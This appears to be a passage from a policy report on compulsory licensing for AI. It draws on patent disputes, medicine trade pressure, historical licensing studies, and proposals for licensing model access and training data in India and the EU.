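The Mannheim judges considered an English interim licence a way to deny patent owners access to a European court. They set penalties of up to €50 million for a breach and €500,000 for each further day, according to Osborne Clarke's *The InterDigital and Amazon SEP saga heats up* (2026). The daily sum is nearly four times the Chinese fine the EU had complained about. The judges also reported the matter to the European Commission's competition and trade departments, which ip fray's *UPC president denies Amazon motion to stay enforcement of InterDigital's anti-interim-license injunction* took as a hint that the EU should bring a WTO case against Britain.

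As English lawyers point out, a declaration forces nobody to grant a licence, but it leaves an owner little real choice. Amazon could have used an interim licence from InterDigital as a complete defence in the UPC, or cited a refusal as evidence that InterDigital was unwilling to license fairly. Amazon's own court papers in England indicated that the purpose was to prevent sales bans elsewhere.

Mannheim's extension of the order to the final terms is much harder to defend. InterDigital had repeatedly told the English court that it did not object to a trial on those terms and that Amazon was not in breach. Meade (2026) recounts in *Amazon.Com, Inc & Ors v Interdigital VC Holdings, Inc & Ors* that the two companies had nearly agreed on how to withdraw all their injunctions, but could not finish because Mannheim objected to a settlement that did not fit its view of which court should decide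 which issues. Amazon therefore had to give up part of a claim that InterDigital was content to see tried. Meade let it do so "with very considerable reservations", because one of the two courts had to stop. By then he had held seven hearings wholly or largely about the injunctions.

Amazon appealed within the UPC. At the hearing on 28 May 2026, the UPC's Court of Appeal gave the preliminary view that Mannheim's original order had not covered the final terms, but that an interim licence might amount to an anti-suit injunction in practice (Bristows' *Rapid reaction*). One judge asked whether any of these orders would be necessary if courts trusted each other. He also rejected the idea that the English court was unusually far-reaching, since the UPC itself now hears claims over foreign patents. InterDigital applied again on 10 July, and the UPC Court of Appeal (2026) issued an order on 15 July.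 If it became a ruling, the preliminary view would leave English courts free to set final terms but make interim licences risky to request.

### Trade pressure over medicines

When a country compels a licence on a medicine patent, the owner can rarely get help from a foreign court, because the licence normally covers only the country that grants it. Companies have turned to their home governments instead. Since 1989 the US Trade Representative has published an annual report, known as Special 301, on countries that it thinks protect intellectual property badly. A country may go on the Watch List or, for more serious complaints, the Priority Watch List. Neither listing carries a penalty by itself. A worse designation, Priority Foreign Country, can lead to an investigation and then to tariffs.

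The United States moved Thailand to its Priority Watch List in 2007, a few months after the Thai health ministry issued compulsory licences for three medicines. Its report that year accepted that WTO rules allowed such licences but criticised a lack of transparency and due process. Thailand stayed on the list for ten years. India was already on it when Natco won its licence for Bayer's cancer drug in March 2012, and the US report published weeks later said that the United States would monitor Indian licensing closely. The United States never brought a WTO case over either country's licences, so no panel decided whether they were lawful.

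The United States brought a WTO case against Brazil over a law that allowed a compulsory licence if the owner did not work the patent there. The WTO set up a panel in early 2001. The United States dropped the case that summer, after Brazil agreed to talk to it before using the law against an American company. Brazil kept the law, and later used a separate public-interest provision to license efavirenz.

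Much of the pressure against compulsory licences is private. In 2016, Colombia's embassy in Washington warned its government that a licence for the cancer drug imatinib could endanger $450 million in American support for the Colombian peace process. The warnings became public only because somebody leaked the embassy's letters, which described conversations with officials and Senate staff. The letters show what Colombian diplomats feared but do not prove that Congress would have withheld the money. Still, the risk of losing that much support could outweigh anything Colombia would save on one drug.

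South Africa faced pressure from companies and governments at once. In 1998, drug companies went to court to challenge a law that allowed the country to import patented medicines from places where the manufacturers sold them more cheaply. They argued that it gave the health minister almost unlimited power over patents. The United States put South Africa on the Watch List and withheld tariff reductions that the country had requested.

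The US government gave way before the companies did. AIDS activists disrupted Vice-President Al Gore's presidential campaign events in 1999, and the US took South Africa off the list that December. In May 2000 President Clinton ordered officials not to press African countries to change laws that promoted access to HIV medicines and complied with TRIPS. The court case opened in Pretoria in March 2001, while campaigners in many countries protested against the companies. On 19 April all 39 remaining companies withdrew and agreed to pay the South African government's legal costs.

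The withdrawal left no judgment on the law, so the case had a political effect but set no legal precedent. Companies learned that suing a poor country over medicines during an epidemic could damage them more than the law they were challenging. South Africa had public support in rich countries, which Thailand and Colombia could not rely on to the same extent. A government that demanded cheaper access to an AI model would probably find such support even harder to win.

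### Orders against an American AI developer

A foreign government has less power over an AI developer than over a drug company. If it licenses a medicine patent, a local factory can make the drug whether or not the patent owner cooperates. But it cannot reach model weights on servers in the United States. It can fine the developer's local subsidiary, seize assets, or perhaps demand copies of the weights from data centres on its own territory. Its remaining option is to refuse market access to a developer that does not share on its terms.

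The strength of that threat depends on how much the market is worth to the developer. If the developer makes $200 million a year in profit in a country but expects the licence to cost it $1 billion a year elsewhere, it will leave. Customers there then lose the service, much as Thai patients risked losing Abbott's new medicines. As with vaccines, the EU could make the threat credibly, while poorer countries would probably have to act as a group.

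The US government can also prevent a willing developer from complying with a foreign compulsory licence. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes this as a licensing system in practice, even though an executive order from the same month disclaimed any licensing requirement. The action did not involve a foreign compulsory licence, but it showed that Washington can cut off access to a leading American model at short notice.

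A developer could therefore end up in Amazon's position, with one government ordering it to share and another forbidding it. The penalties would probably be unequal. The foreign government could impose fines or close its market, while a wilful breach of US export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison. A US developer would almost certainly obey the US government.

The WTO would be unlikely to settle such a dispute. TRIPS sets minimum protection for intellectual property and does not require any country to allow exports of its technology. It also contains an exception for essential security interests. Even if a panel ruled against the United States, it could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer functions, because it has not joined the arbitration arrangement that the EU and China used. The DS611 award might even help the United States. Its lawyers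 could cite the award to argue that an order to hand over model weights frustrates American protection of trade secrets, though the arbitrators ruled only on patents.

Trade retaliation would be quicker than any of this. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. That August Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries with digital taxes or regulations. A country that depends on those chips for its own AI industry would have to weigh losing them against the value of a licence.

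### Distillation without a licence

Some companies may already be getting part of the benefit without permission through distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. This requires access to the stronger model, but not to its weights. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026).

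Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. They have a point, because AI companies commonly use it and it is not in itself illegal. The American complaint has a stronger basis in contract, since OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. How much the Chinese companies gained is also in dispute. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), an unnamed US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

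The dispute makes a compelled licence harder to negotiate. A country might think it modest to ask only for affordable access to a model, without the weights. An American official who has just accused foreign companies of copying models through ordinary access may see that request as a transfer of the technology itself. The developer could limit each user's queries and watch for suspicious patterns, but the licensing country would then depend on the developer to judge which of its users were legitimate.

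## Does compulsory licensing reduce innovation?

Economists have fairly good evidence that compulsory licences help the companies that receive them invent more. They know much less about whether the prospect of such licences discourages owners from investing, because in most of the cases studied the owners had already done the research.

### The incentive argument

A company deciding whether to develop something compares the cost with what it expects to earn, allowing for the chance of failure. Suppose a project costs $1 billion, has a 20 per cent chance of success, and would earn $6 billion if it succeeded and the company kept exclusive rights. The expected return is $1.2 billion, so the company goes ahead. If the government compels a licence after every success, leaving the company with $4 billion, the expected return falls to $800 million and the company drops the project.

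If the company thinks a licence is possible but not certain, its calculation is:

> Expected return = 20% × [(1 − probability of a licence) × $6 billion + probability of a licence × $4 billion]

The project is worth starting as long as the company puts the probability of a licence below 50 per cent. At 10 per cent, the expected return is $1.16 billion. But a weaker project, which would earn $5.1 billion without a licence and $3.4 billion with one, is worth starting only if the company thinks a licence is very unlikely. A 10 per cent probability reduces its expected return from $1.02 billion to $986 million, just below the cost.

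Critics and defenders of compulsory licensing are therefore partly arguing about different things, and both could be right. The Congressional Research Service's *Compulsory Licensing of Patented Inventions* reports the critics' view that "routine" licensing would weaken the incentive to innovate. Epstein and Kieff (2011), who oppose compulsory licences for medicines, likewise stress that patents encourage innovation only if owners can predict that courts will enforce them. The economist Richard Gilbert (2019), in *Compulsory Licensing*, argues that neither anecdotes nor data show harm from infrequent licensing.

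### German chemistry in American hands

During the First World War, the United States seized German-owned patents, and from 1919 the Chemical Foundation licensed 727 of the chemical patents to American firms. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) used this episode to test the worry that firms with cheap access to foreign technology will stop developing their own.

"Compulsory Licensing: Evidence from the Trading with the Enemy Act" compares 336 narrow fields of organic chemistry in which American firms took at least one licence with about 6,900 in which they took none. Tariffs and better scientific training helped American chemists in all of these fields, so they do not easily explain a difference between the two groups. After 1918, American inventors obtained about 0.15 more patents a year in each licensed field than the comparison would predict, an increase of nearly 25 per cent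 on the average of 0.62 per field.

American firms chose which patents to license, and they may have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. To check for this, Moser and Voena repeated the test with French inventors, who could not license the seized patents, and found no effect. They also made an estimate based on all the patents that firms could have licensed in each field, whether or not they did. This estimate was somewhat higher than the original, which suggests that the firms' choices had, if anything, made the original too low.

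The foundation had granted most of the licences by 1922, but the gain was not statistically clear until 1927 and reached full strength only in the early 1930s. One reason for the delay was a lack of know-how. DuPont's first batches of indigo dye came out green. The Winthrop Chemical Company had acquired Bayer's machinery as well as its patents, but could not work out how to make Bayer's 63 drugs, because the authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors.

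### The Bell System patents

In 1949 the US government sued to separate the telephone company AT&T from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment. The Defense Department lobbied for the company, whose research arm, Bell Labs, did a lot of military work. A settlement in January 1956 kept the group, known as the Bell System, together. But Bell had to stay out of every business except telecommunications and license all 7,820 of its existing patents for free. It had previously charged royalties of 1 to 6 per cent.

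Antitrust authorities often combine compulsory licensing with a break-up, so it is hard to tell which of the two affected innovation. The Bell settlement avoids this problem because it required licensing without a break-up. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* that the settlement led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

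An earlier version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), compares 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 patents of other companies from the same year and technology class, which other inventors had cited equally often before 1949. A patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, so citations give a rough count of follow-on inventions. The two groups received similar numbers of citations until 1954. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited the Bell patents 17 per cent more often than the comparison would predict. General Electric, Westinghouse and RCA, which already had licences from Bell and gained nothing from the settlement, did not cite Bell more often. This makes it unlikely that the increase came simply from Bell's fields becoming more popular.

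Individual inventors and young, small companies gained most, increasing their citations by 32 per cent, compared with only about 6 per cent for larger or older companies. A newcomer probably finds it harder to negotiate a licence with a company like Bell because it has few patents of its own to offer in exchange.

The researchers found no increase in innovation in telecommunications equipment, the industry the government had sued over. Bell's local telephone companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones that anyone else had made. A rival could use Bell's technology for free but had almost no customers. Compulsory access to an AI model could have a similar limit. It might help a hospital software company a great deal, but do little for a rival chatbot if the model's owner also controlled the phones or office programs through which people use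 chatbots.

Opening up patents has different effects in different fields. Watzinger and colleagues compare their result with those of two other studies. Galasso and Schankerman found that citations to patents rose by 50 per cent after courts invalidated them, perhaps because companies go to court mainly over patents that block something valuable. Sampat and Williams found that patents on human genes had no effect on follow-on research, so licensing them would not have increased it.

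### What happened to the owners' own research

Even if licensees invent more, compulsory licensing could reduce innovation overall if patent owners cut their research by more. Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2017), in *Compulsory Licensing and Innovation*, found that licensing after the American seizures was associated with a 28 per cent increase in German invention in the affected fields. *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, a summary of the research published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports a 91 per cent increase at the level of individual firms. The effect was strongest in fields that had previously had little competition, which suggests that German firms invented more to stay ahead of new American rivals.

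German firms did not give up on the American market either. According to Moser and Voena, German inventors obtained 259 US patents in these areas of chemistry in 1911, only 32 in 1919, and 353 in 1930. However, they had lost control of their patents in just one foreign country, and because of a war, so they could reasonably expect the United States to respect their new patents in peacetime.

Bell also kept up its research. AT&T's research spending stayed at about 0.5 per cent of revenue from 1949 to 1960, and the staff of Bell Labs grew from 10,000 in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960. Bell built on its own earlier patents slightly less than before, but other companies' follow-on work increased by more than Bell's declined. However, Bell shifted its research towards telecommunications, the only business it was still allowed to be in.

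Bell had unusually little reason to cut back on research, though. Regulators set its telephone prices to give it a certain return on capital, so its income did not depend much on royalties. The settlement took away its royalty income from past inventions, but Bell could still charge "reasonable" royalties on new patents, and these turned out to be close to its old rates.

Many other American companies also had to license their patents in this period. Scherer and Watal (2014), in *Competition Policy and Intellectual Property*, count 107 antitrust decrees between 1941 and January 1959 that required licensing. The decrees covered 40,000 to 50,000 patents, or about 7.5 per cent of all US patents in force in any given year. In a 1977 study, Scherer compared companies under such decrees with others of similar size in the same industries. The companies under decrees spent no less on research relative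 to their sales, and on average somewhat more. This suggests that compulsory licensing did not discourage research, but the government tended to pursue companies with strong technology, which might have spent more than their peers anyway.

Medicines are the harder test, because drug companies rely on patents more than most industries do. A simple comparison of patent owners' inventive activity before and after six compulsory licences on drug patents from the 1980s and 1990s found no uniform decline in patenting or other measures, and very little sign of harm. But six cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect, particularly without a matched group of companies that kept their exclusive rights.

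### Unexpected licences and standing rules

The German firms had invented their dyes and drugs before the United States seized the patents. Bell had applied for more than 82 per cent of the affected patents before 1949, the year the government sued. No licence could have discouraged this research, because it was already finished. In terms of the earlier example, the owners had put the probability of a licence close to zero when they decided to invest. These studies therefore measure the benefit of access quite well but miss most of the research that the prospect of a licence might discourage.

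Patent owners change their behaviour when they expect a compulsory licence. The Bell settlement made patents free only if the patent office had published them before late January 1956. By the first half of 1955 Bell probably knew roughly what the terms would be, and its pending applications began to be published later than those of other companies. Bell seems to have delayed them so that it could charge for the patents. The delay did little harm to society because the research had already been done, but a company that expects a licence can also keep an invention secret or decide not to develop it.

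The American decrees of the 1940s and 1950s come closer to testing how companies behave when they expect compulsory licensing, because after the first few dozen a large company could see that it might be next. But those decrees resolved antitrust cases. The glass-machinery company Hartford-Empire, for example, had to license its patents because it had used them to run a cartel among bottle makers. A company could reduce its risk by staying out of cartels, without inventing any less. A rule that compelled licences for the most important inventions would not give companies that option, because the risk would grow with the value of the invention.

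Canada had a standing rule of this kind for medicines from 1969 until the early 1990s. Generic companies could get a licence to import a patented drug more or less on request, usually for a royalty of 4 per cent. The rule did not stop the world's drug companies from developing new medicines, but Canada was only a small part of their market, so we can infer little from its experience about what would happen if the United States or the EU adopted the same rule.

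The effect of a compulsory licence on innovation depends heavily on the size of the market it covers. If a country provides 1 per cent of a company's profits and a licence halves the profits earned there, the company loses 0.5 per cent of its total profits. If every large market did the same, the company would lose about half. Licences that serve mainly poor countries should therefore have little effect on research, provided the cheap products stay there. The main exception is research on problems that mostly affect poor countries, such as tropical diseases, because the company has no rich customers for those products.

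### An industry that spends far in advance

AI developers commit large sums before they know what their models will earn. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing of 2 November 2026 (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, November 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, so the company is relying on rapid growth, much of which would have to come from models it has not yet built.

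The Bell case is a poor guide to how an AI developer would respond to compulsory licensing. Bell had a regulated monopoly and a fairly secure income, whereas AI developers have to persuade investors to keep funding them. A licence that reduced expected profits could make investors more reluctant within weeks, long before it affected revenue. The German result may not apply to AI either. Competition from American licensees seems to have stimulated German firms most where they had faced little competition before, and the leading AI developers already compete hard with each other.

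A one-off licence would also be worth less in AI than in chemistry. A dye patent could be useful for a decade or more, but developers often replace their leading models within months. A government that wanted lasting benefits would need a standing rule that covered future models, which is the kind of licensing for which the evidence is weakest. Even if the government promised to act only once, investors might not believe it, because the argument for licensing the next model would be just as strong.

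The payment could reduce the damage if it allowed for the risk of failure. In the $1 billion example, the company needs to earn at least $5 billion from a success, because four out of five such projects fail. A payment that covered the cost of the successful project plus an 8 per cent return would come to only $1.08 billion. The European Commission uses this type of formula for Google's search data, which Google collects anyway by running its search engine. If the same formula were applied to a new AI model, the developer would be paid for the training runs that worked but not for those that failed.

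## What would a compulsory licence for AI cover, and who would pay whom?

Under a compulsory licence for AI, users could pay a developer for its model, or developers could pay authors and publishers for the work they train on. Proposals to license training material are further along, with a collecting body planned in India and specific percentages of revenue under discussion in Europe.

### The patents AI companies already share

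In April 2026 Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and the biotechnology company Genentech launched the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL). Its members license one another's patents on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. The Shared AI License Foundation (2026) said at its launch that easier access to these patents would speed up AI development. The pool is also defensive, according to ip fray's *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first-ever patent licensing group*, because SAIL expects some AI patents to end up with companies that make no products and sue those that do.

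CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026) describes the licence as worldwide and royalty-free. Each member pays $25,000 a year, with discounts for smaller companies, and cannot pass its licence on. The licence covers foundation models and the software that supports them, including training software. It excludes hardware, applications, user interfaces and versions of a model built for a particular field.

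In *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership*, the journalist Steve Scherer (2026) reports estimates of each member's contribution. IBM owns about 60.2 per cent of the qualifying patents, Microsoft 31.7 per cent and Anthropic 0.3 per cent.

Sales of access to models are different because they go mostly to three companies. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites figures from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, on what businesses spent to use models through an API. Anthropic received 40 per cent of that spending, OpenAI 27 per cent, Google 21 per cent and Meta 8 per cent. IBM and all other suppliers shared the remaining 4 per cent.

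Patents therefore seem to explain very little of a leading developer's advantage. Google researchers published the basic design behind today's language models in a public 2017 paper. Secret weights and training methods matter more, and the leading developers can also afford more computing power and staff than most rivals. The payments company Block and the design company Figma belong to SAIL, so they may use the techniques in Anthropic's qualifying patents, but they did not receive a copy of Anthropic's model, Claude.

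If a government compelled Anthropic to license those patents, the recipient would get roughly what Block and Figma get for $25,000 a year. That fee would be a poor benchmark for a compulsory royalty, however, because SAIL's members also license their own patents to the others in exchange.

Patents could become more important. OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and xAI had not joined SAIL when it launched, so its members could still face claims from them. The patent attorneys Marks & Clerk expect disputes over FRAND-like duties as the field matures, even though no standards body oversees the pool. CMS adds that the European bodies now writing technical standards under the EU's AI Act have their own patent policies, which could eventually lead to standard-essential patents for AI. For now, a compulsory patent licence would mainly help a company that can already build a competitive model but worries about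 being sued.

Copyright may not give governments much to license either. In *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, the competition lawyer José Zapata Sevilla notes that copyright may not protect AI models at all, because it requires originality and an author, and both are hard to establish for a model. An order to share would probably have to cover the secret weights or the service that runs on them.

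### Three ways to license a model

A government could require a developer to sell access through its interface on equal terms, to place its weights with an approved host, or to let others distil its model.

| Form of licence | What the recipient gets | What it still lacks | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use through an interface | Answers from the current model, which runs on the developer's computers | Control over changes and withdrawal; staff who can build products with it | Misuse by customers, and unauthorised distillation |
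| Weights with an approved host | A copy that the developer cannot switch off | Newer versions, unless the licence includes them; computing power and engineers to run the copy | Theft of the weights |
| Permission to distil | A model of its own, trained on the stronger model's answers | A capable model to start from; computing power and researchers for training | A copy without the original's safeguards |

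Access through an interface is the easiest kind to mandate, because developers already sell it to thousands of companies. The recipient needs no advanced chips, and the developer can watch for misuse. But the recipient depends on the developer's decisions. For example, a hospital that has tested a diagnostic tool with one version of a model has to test it again when the developer retires that version.

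Hosted weights would reduce this dependence. Developers already let cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, which both offer Claude, provide access to their models. Under a compulsory licence, the government rather than the developer would choose the host, which might be a national computing centre.

Weights are much easier to steal than to use. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Running a single copy takes at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and serving a whole country takes many more. A poor country might struggle to pay for the chips, but a thief backed by a large government would not. Whoever holds the weights can also retrain the model to answer requests that the developer trained it to refuse.

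A distillation licence would permit what OpenAI and Anthropic now forbid in their contracts. Suppose the recipient trains its model on a million answers that average 2,000 tokens, the words and fragments of words in which developers measure text. At $10 per million tokens, the answers cost:

> 1 million × 2,000 ÷ 1 million × $10 = $20,000

That is a very small payment for help in building a rival product, so the developer would want more, and a court or agency would have to decide how much. The recipient can keep its new model permanently, but has to repeat the process to benefit from improvements in the original. The copy may also comply with requests that the original would refuse, and the developer cannot see what people do with it.

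Access through an interface is probably the best of the three for people who mainly need affordable services, because it requires the least from them and poses the smallest security risk. A government that wants to stop depending on foreign suppliers would instead need hosted weights or a distilled model, and would have to pay for computing power and staff as well as the licence.

### The case for equal access

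The most developed proposal for compelled access covers only the interface. Ramzanali and Rajan, writing for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, want American law to impose a neutrality rule on model providers. A provider that sells access to outside companies could not unreasonably discriminate among similar customers in access, speed, price or quality, or favour its own products. It could still offer different tiers at different prices and refuse customers for reasons such as fraud, security risks or links to hostile states.

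The idea comes from net neutrality, which stops internet providers from slowing down or blocking particular websites. Ramzanali and Rajan also compare it to older rules for telephone companies and railways, and to the duty to serve all comers that English courts have imposed on innkeepers since at least the fourteenth century.

Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose program helps people write software. By April 2025 it was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, and many of its customers used Claude through it. In early May, news outlets reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf it would cut off its direct access to some Claude models within five days. A spokesperson said Anthropic was giving priority to lasting partnerships because its capacity was limited. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said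 it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

Anthropic had another reason to be unhelpful, since it sells a competing program, Claude Code. Ramzanali and Rajan argue that this conflict of interest is built into the industry, because model suppliers compete with their customers and invest in some of them. They worry that a start-up will lose its supplier if it becomes successful enough. Anthropic later restricted the use of Claude by xAI, a customer of Anthropic's customer Cursor.

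Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, make the same case for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They would also bar providers from using their customers' data to build copycat products. They point out that Europe's Digital Markets Act already bans this kind of favouritism on the platforms it covers, but that the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI.

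Congress could pass a neutrality rule, or the Federal Trade Commission could try to issue one under its existing powers. A court could impose neutrality as an antitrust remedy, or companies could adopt it voluntarily. Ramzanali and Rajan prefer a statute. They expect a Commission rule to end up in court, and think antitrust cases would take too long and bind only one developer at a time. They have little faith in voluntary rules, because companies have no incentive to limit themselves without political pressure.

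The Windsurf case shows that a supplier can harm a customer quickly, and some users left. It is weaker evidence that any one model is indispensable, because Windsurf kept operating, found a new owner after the OpenAI deal collapsed, and by late 2025 offered more than 20 models, including Anthropic's.

A neutrality rule would also do less for benefit sharing than its supporters' comparison with public utilities might suggest. It would entitle a start-up in Nairobi to the same price as a similar one in San Francisco, but that price may be far more than the Nairobi start-up's customers can afford. If a developer charged less in Kenya, a Californian customer might complain of discrimination. A legislature could avoid this by stating that discounts for poorer countries are reasonable.

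### The case for a strict test

In a 2024 article, Zapata Sevilla accepts that refusing to share a model could break EU competition law, but he wants courts to order access only in exceptional cases. He argues that they should return to the strict conditions of *Magill* and *Bronner*, which EU authorities relaxed in the Microsoft case and later ones.

Zapata Sevilla argues that large technology companies dominate their original businesses, such as search or office software, but compete with one another in new ones. Microsoft, for example, used OpenAI's technology to challenge Google in search, and Google responded by adding its own models to its products. Forcing companies to share while they are still competing for a new market could reduce their incentive to invest in it. Some people reply that these companies have already earned enough from their monopolies to pay for their research. He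 answers that this counts only their successes and ignores expensive failures such as Windows Phone and Google Plus.

He also opposes access rules written in advance. Under EU case law, the strict conditions do not apply when a regulation already requires a company to give access, so such a regulation would also make it easier to prove an abuse. He thinks access problems are likely only for the most capable models that serve a broad public, since smaller or specialised models face more competition.

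The requirement that an input be indispensable may be too strict for digital markets, where a rival can nearly always build an alternative in principle. Zapata Sevilla therefore suggests relaxing the requirement and examining the owner's reasons for refusing more closely. A court could ask whether the owner gave up short-term profit to harm a competitor, as in *Aspen Skiing*.

In the Windsurf case, the result might depend on whether Anthropic had spare computing capacity, and a court would have to get the records from Anthropic itself.

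Opponents of intervention argue that the market already limits what a leading developer can do, because one that overcharges or mistreats its customers will lose them as soon as a competitor releases something better. Menlo's figures give this some support, since OpenAI's share of the market fell from about half at the end of 2023 to 27 per cent two years later. The Mercatus Center also objects that compulsory data sharing discourages companies from building platforms in the first place, and this objection would apply to models too.

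Ramzanali and Rajan call such a market a "serial monopoly". Each leader may dominate for only a few months, but that can be long enough to ruin a start-up that depends on it. They add that small leads could grow into lasting ones, especially if models become able to improve themselves. The disagreement with Zapata Sevilla is therefore largely about how the market will develop. A strict test does little damage if the lead keeps passing between developers, but if one developer pulls far ahead, the test may allow access only after that developer's customers have gone out of business.

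### Can a licence keep pace with the technology?

An order to share a model has to take effect before the model is out of date. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The dispute between Optis and Apple, now in its eighth year, has lasted about 30 times as long as that lead.

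Such a small gap between open and closed models considerably weakens the case for compulsory licensing. A company that loses access to a closed model can download an open one that is nearly as good, without asking a court. It would still need chips and engineers to run the model, or have to pay a cloud company to run it, but the same would be true under a compulsory licence for hosted weights.

The three-month figure comes from general benchmark scores, and the gap in particular skills could be larger. The figure also depends on companies continuing to publish their weights. If American officials are right that Chinese models have caught up mainly through distillation, the argument that the market already spreads the technology rests partly on copying that the leading developers are trying to stop. The gap would widen if they succeeded.

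Speed also affects what kind of rule could work. Zapata Sevilla proposes that courts judge each refusal separately, but a court would usually decide after the model had been replaced. A neutrality rule could apply from the day a model went on sale, but it would need a regulator able to restore access within days. Windsurf, for example, had five days before it lost its direct access.

### India's licence for training material

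India's plan, under which AI developers would be the licensees, comes from a committee that its Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) appointed in April 2025. DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025) proposes the mandatory blanket licence, which would work as follows:

1. A developer may train its models on any copyrighted work that it has accessed lawfully, without asking the owner.
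2. Once it sells a product based on the model, it pays a percentage of its revenue to a central non-profit body that copyright owners run and the government designates.
3. A committee appointed by the government sets the percentage, and courts can review it.
4. The central body passes the money to one organisation for each class of work, such as music. Authors who do not belong to that organisation can still be paid if they register their works.

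The European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI copyright licensing* (2025) states that the percentage in India's plan would apply to global gross revenue, so a developer would owe money in India on what it earned in the United States. The plan also includes royalties for past use, according to BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*, so a developer that had already trained and sold a model would still have to pay.

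Most of the technology companies the committee consulted wanted the right to train for free, while every representative of the content industry wanted voluntary licences. The committee rejected both options because it thought that voluntary deals would take start-ups too much time and money, and that free training would leave authors with no way to claim payment.

The committee also considered letting authors opt out. It concluded that this would mostly help large publishers, because individual authors may not know they can opt out and cannot easily tell whether a developer has respected their choice. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and wanted developers to be able to train for free on publicly available material unless the owner had opted out in a form that software can read.

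A July 2026 ruling by the Delhi High Court has since weakened the authors' position. The court refused to order OpenAI to stop using articles from the Indian news agency ANI while their case continues. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) describes it as the first Indian decision on whether training a language model infringes copyright. Justice Amit Bansal took the provisional view that OpenAI's training was fair dealing, a use that copyright law permits without a licence. He added that building such a model would be "economically unviable" if training required licences from many sources (reported by Thyagarajan in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*).

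The judge's concern about many separate licences counts against voluntary deals, but a single blanket licence was designed to solve that problem. His view of fair dealing matters more. If it survives the full trial, developers like OpenAI will owe authors nothing for such training under current law, and India's parliament would have to create a new duty to pay for authors to be paid. Parliament would then be charging companies for training they already had the right to do, rather than offering them permission in exchange for a royalty.

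The committee has made little visible progress since. It had promised a second paper, on who owns AI output, by February 2026, but Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that the paper was still not ready.

### Europe's proposed levy

A similar idea is under discussion in the EU, where copyright owners can currently opt out of having their works used for commercial AI training. Open Future, a European think tank that works on open access to knowledge, published *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) as its contribution to a European Commission consultation. The paper proposes that companies selling access to AI models in the EU pay a percentage of that revenue into a single fund. In exchange, copyright owners could no longer opt out for material that is publicly available online.

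The duty to pay would depend on where a company sells access, so an American developer could not escape it by training its model in Texas. Researchers and developers who release open-source models would owe nothing unless somebody sold access to the model. Publishers could keep material behind a paywall and license it separately. They could still charge for other uses, such as a chatbot looking up an article to answer a question.

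Collecting societies would distribute most of the money to authors and other copyright owners, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed share would support libraries, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects. This would pay a wider group than India's plan, on the grounds that developers also benefit from institutions that maintain material without owning its copyright.

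Open Future has not proposed a rate or drafted legislation, and it lists several unsettled questions, including the size of each share. It consulted the French developer Mistral, whose chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had earlier called for a levy of 1 to 1.5 per cent of revenue. European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content* likened Mensch's plan to a "compulsory purchase order", because authors would lose the right to refuse and to negotiate a price. Mistral has an interest in a modest, predictable charge that would also protect it from lawsuits.

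A study for the European Parliament (2025) compared several systems and found that a compulsory licence with a regulator-set rate was best for overall welfare under most of its assumptions. It concluded that relying on voluntary licences would leave developers with too little training data, and that free use would reduce the incentive to create new work.

Parliament itself has instead adopted a report that favours a market in licences, though Open Future's *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* objects that the report does not explain how such a market would come about. Parliament's legal affairs committee rejected flat-rate training licences, according to IP and Legal Filings' *European Parliament Rejects Flat-Rate AI Training Licenses*. Many authors and publishers dislike these licences because a flat rate ignores differences in the value of individual works.

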